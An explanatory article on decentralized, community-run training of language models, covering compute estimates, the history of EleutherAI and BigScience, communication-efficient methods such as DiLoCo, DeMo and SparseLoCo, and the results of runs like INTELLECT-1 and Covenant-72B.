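# Decentralized community training as a source of AI models with their own values

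## Why communities want to train their own models

Decentralized community training means training an AI model on computers in many places that belong to different owners and exchange results over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers, small companies and networks that pay contributors in cryptocurrency tokens have all used it to make language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want cheaper computing. Others want to study models that companies keep private, or want people outside the large AI companies to decide what a model will say, refuse and favor.

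Most people with that last wish alter a model whose weights a company has released, rather than train one from scratch. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. VentureBeat reported that the research group Nous Research made its 2024 model Hermes 3 this way, from Meta's Llama 3.1. People have had many models to choose from. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists key releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in August 2026.

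Building on a downloaded model is cheap and it works, but it leaves a community dependent on the company for the next model. A group that builds on Llama can keep its copy, but it cannot make Meta publish a successor. If Meta stops, the group's model will fall further behind the strongest ones. The company also sets the terms of use. According to Lambert, Kimi K3's license requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models let Google restrict their use remotely. Google has since released Gemma 4 under a standard permissive license, and DeepSeek's models also have one, so licenses are probably a smaller worry than whether companies will keep releasing models.

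### How a model gets its skills and its manners

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement from CNRS, the French national research center, describes the same process.

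The product is a base model, which continues text and does little else. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions, since web pages often list several in a row. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the documentation for a base model that volunteers released in 2021, warns that the model will not respond the way ChatGPT does, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to follow instructions.

That further work is called post-training. One method is to show the model example answers and have it imitate them. In the other main method, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the common recipe, in which the model writes a group of answers, called rollouts, to one prompt, a program scores each against the rest of the group, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones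 less likely. If a model tries a math problem eight times and gets it right three times, training pushes it toward what it did in those three. If the math checker is replaced with a judge that rewards frankness about politics, or refusal of certain requests, the same procedure shapes the model's values instead of its skills.

A rule of thumb gives the computation that training needs:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters (weights), and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to calculate how each weight should change takes about 4 more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, uses these figures and leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less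 than 10 percent of the total. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The same sum works for a decentralized run. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the company Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters, and its makers used 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a fifth of what GPT-3 took four years earlier.

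Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's method for estimating training compute therefore counts only the parameters used for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this method to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times higher.

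The compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately, because the model must generate text before it can learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts this compute at 8 FLOP per parameter for each token of a rollout, or 10 if a reference copy of the model also processes the text.

The rule also explains why altering someone else's weights is so popular. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience, an international research collaboration, pretrained its model BLOOM on 366 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on a wide range of tasks with 13 billion, under 4 percent as many. The gains from fine-tuning leveled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens. Anyone who starts from released weights skips the expensive pretraining but inherits whatever the company put into the model.

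### Three meanings of "decentralized"

Discussions of decentralized AI conflate three things. Scattered hardware means the machines are in different places. Open participation means outsiders can join the work without an organizer's approval. Collective control over values means a group uses an agreed procedure to decide what the model should say, refuse and aim for.

If one company trained a hypothetical model for schools across its own data centers in Ohio and Finland, the hardware would be scattered, but outsiders could neither join nor vote. If the company moved everything into one building and let anyone contribute code and texts, participation would be open, but its managers would still make the final decisions. If forty school boards rented the building, hired engineers and voted on what answers pupils should get from the model, they would control its values collectively, but the hardware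 would be in one place and outsiders could not join.

The Ohio and Finland case resembles real projects. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft, Google and other large companies are connecting enormous data centers that could together train one model. Training a model across sites in this way would not give a community control over it.

Open participation nearly always scatters the hardware, because volunteers bring computers from many places, but it doesn't settle who makes the decisions. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on a permissionless network, which any machine meeting the technical requirements could join. The training started from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so contributors supplied computation to a model that already reflected Alibaba's choices.

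### The answers to GPT-3

In early 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, citing malicious uses, and then published them later that year, as InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) recalled. It kept GPT-3's weights private. On June 11, 2020, it announced an API that lets approved customers send in text and get text back without receiving the model itself. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, models of this size were too expensive for most people to run, and a company can cut off an abusive customer but cannot adjust access to a model it has already published. The third reason is sound, and it applies equally to a volunteer group's model. But critics disliked exactly this control, because it let OpenAI set the terms of access.

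A month later, in July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Anyone could join, and most early members were software engineers and hobbyists, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). One recruit described himself as "one of the salty people" still waiting for access to the API.

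Google, rather than the volunteers, supplied the hardware, lending its AI chips through a research program. OpenAI had not released its training text, so the volunteers assembled a collection of more than 800 gigabytes, which they named the Pile. EleutherAI released two small models in March 2021 and GPT-J in June. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters and took about five weeks to train. It roughly matched the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a passage, EleutherAI reported 66.1 percent for GPT-J, 67.4 for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 78.9 for the full one. The GPT-3 scores came from OpenAI's own testing, so small differences mean little, but the gap of almost 13 points between GPT-J and the full GPT-3 is meaningful.

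EleutherAI, a volunteer group, planned to train a model on GPT-3's scale and publish the weights. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised the group enough graphics processors (GPUs) to do so, with no payment on either side. By that summer the volunteers had code that could handle 175 billion parameters but were waiting for hardware during a global chip shortage, according to EleutherAI's history of its first year (2021). On February 9, 2022, they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of the intended size. They trained it on twelve servers with eight GPUs each, joined by a fast local network. EleutherAI (2022) reported that it averaged 49.3 percent on seven language tests, compared with 54.0 percent for the largest GPT-3. On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, where guessing earns 25 percent, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0 percent and the largest GPT-3 scored 33.4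 percent.

In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report one area, arithmetic, where GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B consistently beat GPT-3 models. They tentatively attribute this to the number of equations in the Pile. If that is right, the volunteers gave their model different strengths from GPT-3's by choosing their own data.

The same paper responds to OpenAI's argument about misuse. It argues that governments and companies are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model, and that outside researchers need the weights to study the dangers. The paper gives no measurements for the first claim, but published studies that relied on earlier releases support the second.

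BigScience was larger. The company Hugging Face and French language researchers founded the project, which grew out of a French public grant of time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) announced the project's model, BLOOM, on July 12, 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages. Training it took 384 GPUs about three and a half months.

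Values were part of BigScience's motive. *BLOOM* argues that when developers put their own definitions of performance first, their values displace those of the people a model affects. One of its examples is a block list that was meant to remove pornography from training text but also removed text by and about LGBTQ+ people. The project guided its choices by an ethical charter that participants wrote together. That brought it closer to collective control than EleutherAI, though Phang and colleagues pointed out that BigScience's discussions took place in an invitation-only workspace.

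BLOOM scored about the same as the original GPT-3 on a broad set of English tests, but below the better version OpenAI had by then.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | withheld | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 470 billion | 5.7 × 10²² |
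| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |

A public project matched GPT-3 two years later, using somewhat more computation than OpenAI had. These groups avoided depending on OpenAI, but each depended on a donor instead, whether Google, CoreWeave or the French state. EleutherAI, for example, had to wait when CoreWeave's chips were late. None of the three models was trained on computers scattered across different places.

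The newer groups hope to use many contributors' machines instead of relying on a single donor. Prime Intellect wants communities, not just large corporations, to be able to do large-scale training. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) reported in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 30 independent providers supplied computing power for INTELLECT-1, with up to 14 nodes (participants' machines or groups of machines) working at once. Nous Research describes its mission more in terms of values. According to VentureBeat, it wants AI development to be personalized and unrestricted. Pluralis Research aims to pool computers over the internet for runs too large for any one participant, and it splits the model among them so that people with consumer graphics cards can take part. Covenant AI trains models over the internet through a network called Templar, the largest active one that Epoch AI could find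 in December 2025.

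## Pretraining over ordinary internet connections

EleutherAI and BigScience trained their models on machines in one place, connected by fast cables. A group that pools computers in different homes and offices has to use internet connections that are thousands of times slower.

The usual way to split training among machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. At each step, it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing which way and how strongly to adjust that weight. The machines average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. Machines training a model with 10 billion weights must exchange 10 billion numbers at every step, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

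Datacenters have the wiring for this. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, a report from Pluralis Research, put the links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and those between servers at tens of gigabytes. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), or 7.5 megabytes. It then works out how long DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take to train over such lines. DeepSeek's run had about 235,000 steps. With 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving another takes

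2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

and 235,000 exchanges take about 5,000 years, before counting any time for computation. To finish in three months, a group would have to cut the traffic about 20,000-fold.

Ordinary training also requires every machine to finish the current step before any can start the next, so a single broken machine stops the rest. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, in a datacenter with 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Volunteers can also switch off their computers whenever they like.

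### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

Most decentralized pretraining builds on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described. The nodes talk to each other only once every few hundred steps. One round goes like this:

1. Every node starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for H steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes.
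3. Node i subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the last exchange.
4. The nodes send each other their pseudo-gradients and average them into Δ.
5. All nodes apply the average to the old weights in one outer step, and the next round begins.

The outer step could simply replace the old weights with the average of the copies, but Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They got better results with momentum, a running total m of past changes that keeps the weights moving in directions on which successive rounds agree:

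m ← βm + Δ
θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here β sets how slowly old changes fade, and α is the size of the step.

In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. A third model, also trained with the same data and computation, reached 14.72, but it took eight times as many sequential steps and therefore eight times as long.

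The interval matters less than one might expect. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

A model of 150 million parameters is tiny, though, and DiLoCo alone does not reduce bandwidth needs enough for large ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary training needed links of 324 gigabits per second for the chips to spend even half their time computing. DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second, still 28 times Epoch AI's figure for a home connection.

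Nodes can send less data by rounding the numbers they exchange. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 100 training steps and sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), by several of the DiLoCo researchers, describes a way to spread the exchange out, in which nodes synchronize one part of the model at a time while they continue training. Epoch AI estimates that combining this method with infrequent exchange and 4-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold.

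Streaming by itself lowers the peak load on the connection but doesn't change the total amount of data sent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a model of about 1 billion parameters, with the layers divided into three groups. The largest single transfer fell from 35 megabytes to 12, and the model was just as good.

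### DeMo and DisTrO: sending less each time

Nous Research's method, *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), still has machines exchange data at every training step but shrinks the messages. It builds on the observation that most of what machines send each other in ordinary training is redundant.

Each node keeps its own momentum and sends only the strongest parts of it. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), which combines DeMo with DiLoCo, gives a short form of the algorithm. In slightly simplified notation, with g for the node's new gradient:

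m ← βm + g
q ← the k strongest components of m
m ← m − q
θ ← θ − ηQ

Q combines all the nodes' messages q, and η is the step size. In the third line, a node subtracts from its momentum what it has just sent and keeps the rest, so a small but persistent change builds up until it is large enough to be sent. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the nodes kept sending nearly the same components and training suffered. Subtracting only a fifth of what a node had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

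To find the strongest components, a node cuts each table of momentum values into blocks of 64 by 64 and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the block's 4,096 numbers as a mixture of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, some broad and some fine. The node sends the strengths and positions of the k strongest patterns, and the receivers reverse the transform. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* compares this to JPEG, which compresses photographs with the same transform. DeMo keeps the strongest patterns, whether broad or fine, while JPEG consistently sacrifices the fine ones.

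The comparison explains the mechanics better than it explains the success. Momentum values have no obvious reason to vary smoothly like the pixels of a photograph, and Peng and colleagues found that random patterns did marginally better than waves. They kept the waves because computers can calculate them quickly. What probably helps is that every pattern touches all the weights in its block, so a short message still adjusts many weights at once. Sarfi and colleagues, half of whom work at Covenant AI, found that cutting the tables into blocks did most of the work. Without the transform, their version of DeMo ended with a loss of 2.87 instead of 2.83. With neither blocks nor transform it ended at 3.48. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.)

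DisTrO is Nous Research's name for the family of methods that grew out of this work. In its Psyche network, nodes work on the next training step while messages from the previous one are still arriving. They can also send only the position and sign of each chosen component, which makes messages less than a third of the size. Nous Research says the magnitudes add practically no useful information, but doesn't support this with a comparison of final loss.

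DisTrO's advertised reduction in data transfer is larger than the one measured in pretraining. The Decoder's *New DisTrO training method could democratize AI training of large language models* reported a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold. In the same article, pretraining a 1.2-billion-parameter model with DisTrO cut data transfer from 74.4 gigabytes per step to 86.8 megabytes, an 857-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold figure is what the DisTrO team said might be possible in fine-tuning.

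Peng and colleagues report more modest numbers in more detail. They trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 of Nvidia's H100 datacenter chips. For the 300-million-parameter model, each chip sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, or 85 times less. For the model with about 1 billion parameters, each chip sent 55 megabytes instead of 2,417, or 44 times less. On three standard tests, both models scored at least as well as models trained the ordinary way. Stronger compression was possible but somewhat reduced accuracy.

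Peng and colleagues qualify these results in two ways. First, the ordinary runs used recommended settings rather than fully tuned ones. When the team tuned AdamW thoroughly on a shorter run, DeMo did worse than AdamW for the same number of steps. Second, DeMo reduces downloads less than uploads, because every node has to download every other node's message, so downloads grow with the network. In one example with eight nodes, uploads shrank 128-fold and downloads only 16-fold. With 64 nodes and the same settings, downloads would shrink by half. The team designed DeMo for a small number of computing centers, each acting as one large node.

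### SparseLoCo and the sums behind Covenant-72B

DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer and DeMo makes them smaller, so combining them should multiply the savings, but the obvious way to combine them fails. When Sarfi and colleagues had DiLoCo's nodes send only the largest entries of their pseudo-gradients, the model got much worse. They suspect that the outer momentum kept repeating those entries until they overwhelmed the rest.

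Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and gives each node a memory of what it has not yet sent, called error feedback. Node r, after its H inner steps, calculates

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ
sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))
eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

and all R nodes then update the shared model:

θ ← θ − α · (s₁ + … + s_R) ÷ R

Here eᵣ is the unsent remainder and sᵣ is the message. Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds them to a few bits. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round, and only entries above 0.8 are sent. With β at 0.95, the node's total for that weight is 0.3 in the first round, 0.585 in the second and 0.856 in the third, when the node sends it. The total is slightly below the 0.9 that three rounds would add up to, because β shrinks the remainder each time it is carried over.

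This memory also works like the momentum it replaces, because both add up changes over many rounds. Sarfi and colleagues tested the idea by changing DiLoCo one part at a time. Removing its outer momentum raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Giving each node its own momentum and deleting the largest entries after every round brought the loss back down to 2.761.

The next comparison of the methods used a 512-million-parameter model, eight nodes and 10 billion tokens. The percentages in the table are the share of entries each node sent. The total amount of data sent is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

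| Method | Sent per exchange | Exchanges | Sent per node in all | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

At its better setting, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with about 890 times less traffic. Raising the share of each update that nodes sent to 25 percent increased the loss to 2.77, probably because little remained in the nodes' memories to act as momentum.

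The ranking of the rival methods is less certain. Peng and colleagues compared DeMo with DiLoCo at similar compression and found DeMo better. But each team's method came out ahead in its own tests, which is a reason to trust both rankings a little less.

Rounding to 2 bits did no harm in these tests, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the model, with a loss of 4.79. Nous Research's finding that signs are enough therefore does not apply to SparseLoCo. The version of DeMo that Peng and colleagues tested applies only the sign of the combined update, which may be why it does not need magnitudes.

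Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to pretrain Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the settings: 30 inner steps per round, and 64 values sent from every block of 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits can number 4,096 places. That makes

64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.219 bits per parameter

For 72 billion parameters this comes to about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 for a full pseudo-gradient in 32-bit numbers, which is the 146-fold compression that the team reports. Compared with the 16-bit numbers used by the ordinary run in the table, the compression would be 73-fold. Exchanging only once every 30 inner steps saves another factor of 30, for a total reduction of about 4,400-fold compared with exchanging full 32-bit gradients at every step. Most of each message consists of positions, which take 12 bits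 each. A more efficient code could in theory reduce that to about 7.4, but the team found that its attempts slowed the system too much.

Lidin and colleagues report that nodes computed for 20 minutes per round and then communicated for 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1's nodes, which trained a model one-seventh the size, computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 8.3 minutes, so their chips were busy 82 percent of the time.

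The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same passage, which are at most 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. At 110 Mbps, a 2-gigabyte upload takes 143 seconds. Downloading the messages of 19 other nodes at 500 Mbps takes another 10 minutes. Sarfi and colleagues describe 70 seconds as a measurement on a test node with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 participants, and neither paper explains the gap. Some of the transfer may have happened outside the time they counted, or the messages may have been smaller, but these are guesses. If the nodes had to send and then receive everything at the quoted speeds while their chips sat idle, the chips would be busy about 62 percent of the time. The run would still be possible, but much slower. Until the measured time is explained, the calculated traffic is a safer basis for planning a similar network.

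Each of Covenant's nodes uploads its message to Cloudflare's online storage, and the others download it from there. This spares each node from uploading its message 19 times, but it makes a run with scattered hardware rely on one company's service. *NoLoCo*, a method for models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, addresses the download problem differently, by having each node mix its weights with those of a few others instead of averaging across all nodes at once. Its estimated synchronization time for a few hundred chips is about a tenth of DiLoCo's.

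### Splitting the model across nodes

All these methods require every node to hold the entire model, which excludes most people. Training with AdamW means storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.15 terabytes for Covenant-72B. Covenant AI expected each participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 datacenter chips, which together have about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Nous Research chose 40 billion parameters for its Consilience model so that it would fit on a single server of H100-class chips during training. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough at 16 bytes per parameter to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

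The alternative is to split the model so that no node needs all of it. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A small batch of text enters at the first stage. Each node runs its input through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to a node with the next stage. After the last stage, the system compares the predictions with the real text and sends corrections back through the stages so that each node can adjust its own weights. Several batches move through at once to keep the nodes busy.

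Nodes now send activations and corrections over the internet instead of pseudo-gradients. They have to do this for every batch, which is difficult on a slow connection but becomes less of a problem as models grow. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) attributes this to what it calls the square-cube law. If a model's layers become twice as wide, each token's activations double in size, but the tables of weights double in both directions, so the computation per token quadruples. A node then spends longer computing for every megabyte it sends. The paper reports that some of the larger models can already train at peak efficiency over connections of a few hundred Mbps.

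Many homes have less than that, and activations are harder to compress than gradients because an error in one stage's output feeds into the next stage and grows. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), from Pluralis, addresses this by training the model so that its activations stay within a small, agreed subspace. A node sends only the coordinates within that subspace, and the next node reconstructs the full activations without loss. Similarly, a dot in a room needs three coordinates, but two are enough if everyone knows which tabletop it lies on. The team reports up to 100-fold compression. Over 80 Mbps connections, models with billions of parameters learned as well as they did in a datacenter with 100 Gbps links.

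The approach is usable only if the activations are compressed. According to Avraham and colleagues, uncompressed activations amount to hundreds of megabits per batch at every boundary between stages. Sending that much data over an 80 Mbps connection takes several seconds, but 100-fold compression reduces the time to a few hundredths of a second.

Pluralis used this technique to train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. A seventh of the model needs about 20 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte card. According to Avraham and colleagues, 330 contributor nodes took part over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Many nodes held copies of the same stage and periodically averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens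 as a centralized setup with H100s.

Splitting the model makes departures more disruptive, since a batch cannot finish if a stage is missing. SWARM handles this by sending the batch to another node with the same stage. But Blagoev and colleagues note that if a node crashes while the corrections are on their way back, SWARM has to redo the batch from the start. Their system repairs only the broken part of the route, and it cut training time by up to 45 percent in tests with frequent crashes. Training of Pluralis-8B continued as nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times.

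### The price of adding nodes

Even with a perfect connection, a network that rarely synchronizes loses some efficiency with each extra copy of the model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them recovers only part of what each has learned. Results in the DiLoCo paper already hinted at this. Going from one node to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but going from eight to 64 lowered it only to 14.96, despite using eight times as much computation and data.

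Charles and colleagues at Google measured more carefully how training with several copies affects a model's loss. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies, keeping the total number of tokens the same however many copies shared them. With eight copies, loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest of these models and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. With two copies, the largest did slightly better than in ordinary training. They also trained a 10-billion-parameter model with at most four copies, and its loss was 0.3 percent higher.

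These percentages look small, but loss falls so slowly with scale that a percent or two is expensive to win back. Charles and colleagues summarize their results in a formula, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

With eight copies the last term is 1.024, so the loss is 2.4 percent higher than with one. Matching the loss of a single copy takes a model about 1.28 times as large. In the paper, the amount of training text increases in proportion to model size, so computation grows with the square of model size, to about 1.6 times as much. Epoch AI reads the paper's tables as showing that about 1.5 times as much computation is needed.

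Extending this to 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI estimates that training would take six times as much computation as centralized training. The figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation required by 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and the result depends heavily on the formula used. The formula above, fitted to the same experiments, gives nearly 9.

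The larger problem is that Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies, and the penalty for adding copies may not keep growing at the same rate. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 32 copies, exchanging updates every 50 steps. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.81 with eight copies to 2.93 with 32, and SparseLoCo's from 2.78 to 2.88, while the loss from ordinary training stayed at 2.69. If loss depends on model size roughly as it did in Google's tests, making up for the increase from eight to 32 copies would take about twice the computation, compared with only 1.3 times under Epoch AI's rule. But this was a small model, and in Google's results the penalty shrinks as models grow. At 2 billion parameters and 16 copies, SparseLoCo finished with a loss of 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training.

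Sixfold is a reasonable first guess for planning, but the true figure at 10,000 copies could easily be a few times higher or lower, because none of these teams tested more than 64.

A network can avoid most of this loss of efficiency by having a few large nodes instead of many small ones. Covenant AI did this, combining the work of at most 20 participants per round, but only people with access to eight B200s can take part.

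## What the decentralized pretraining runs produced

Since late 2024, Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis have each pretrained a language model with more than 8 billion parameters over the internet. The largest run completed by December 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B. In March 2026 its makers called it the largest so far, and Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used about an eighteenth as much computation. University projects are smaller still. For *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), Luo, Cai and colleagues linked machines at several universities to pretrain models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

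| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP by 6ND | Running time | Nodes at once | Hardware per node | Entry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 42 days | up to 14 | 8 H100s | by approval | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | – | 8 H100-class chips | by approval | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 80 days (estimate) | 16.9 on average | at least 8 B200s | open | 67.1 |
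| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 40 days | about 60, plus 44 run by Pluralis | one card with at least 24 GB | open, up to a cap | – |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four answers, so guessing earns about 25 percent. The scores in the table come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models in the same way, without worked examples. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 instead of 32.7 when Jaghouar and colleagues gave it five worked examples before each question. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by several points because of how the models were tested.

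The running time for Covenant-72B is an estimate from the run's settings. In each step, a node worked through 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, and a round had 30 steps. With 16.9 nodes, that makes

16.9 × 192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 199 million tokens per round

At about 21 minutes per round, 1.1 trillion tokens take some 5,500 rounds, or 80 days if nothing ever stops.

### Working networks, weak models

INTELLECT-1 ran in October and November 2024. Prime Intellect decided who could take part. The 30 contributors included companies such as Hugging Face and Hyperbolic, along with people who gave only an online handle. Jaghouar and colleagues started with four nodes and reached 14, in up to eight datacenters across North America, Europe and Asia. A new node joined every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current weights. Training continued through most departures,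 but when four of twelve nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 itself was weak. Meta's first LLaMA models, from early 2023, are a reasonable comparison because Meta trained the smaller ones on the same amount of text. On MMLU with five worked examples, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent, between LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9). On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending, it scored 72.3 percent, compared with 78.2 for LLaMA-7B. It solved 8.1 percent of a set of grade-school math problems.

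Arcee AI, a partner in the project, wrote that INTELLECT-1 was about a year behind the best models of its size, and named Llama 2 as an example. This understated the gap, because Llama 2 was already 16 months old and Meta had since released the much stronger Llama 3.1.

Jaghouar and colleagues note that the leading models of the time were trained on about ten times as many tokens. That probably explains most of the gap, and it would have held back a model trained in a single datacenter just as much. It is unknown how much the scattered hardware added to the gap, because Prime Intellect had no matching run in one datacenter. A commenter on the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* raises this objection and adds that in an earlier test, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four nodes, Prime Intellect needed 20 percent more computation to match a single cluster.

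Post-training improved INTELLECT-1 a lot, and the assistant version scored 49.9 percent on MMLU and 38.6 percent on the math problems. Some of that improvement came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because the team trained the assistant partly to reproduce that model's predictions.

Nous Research had a similar experience with larger models. After a test run of a 15-billion-parameter model in late 2024, it started Consilience 40B in 2025, which was then the largest decentralized pretraining run. The resulting model scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

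Despite that score, the model had learned a good deal about ordinary language. It got 63.7 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing also earns 25 percent. Several models trained in conventional datacenters show the same pattern. In Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B all scored between 26 and 27 percent on MMLU and between 68 and 79 percent on HellaSwag. Exam questions require specific facts and the ability to match an answer with the right letter, an ability that seems to develop late in training.

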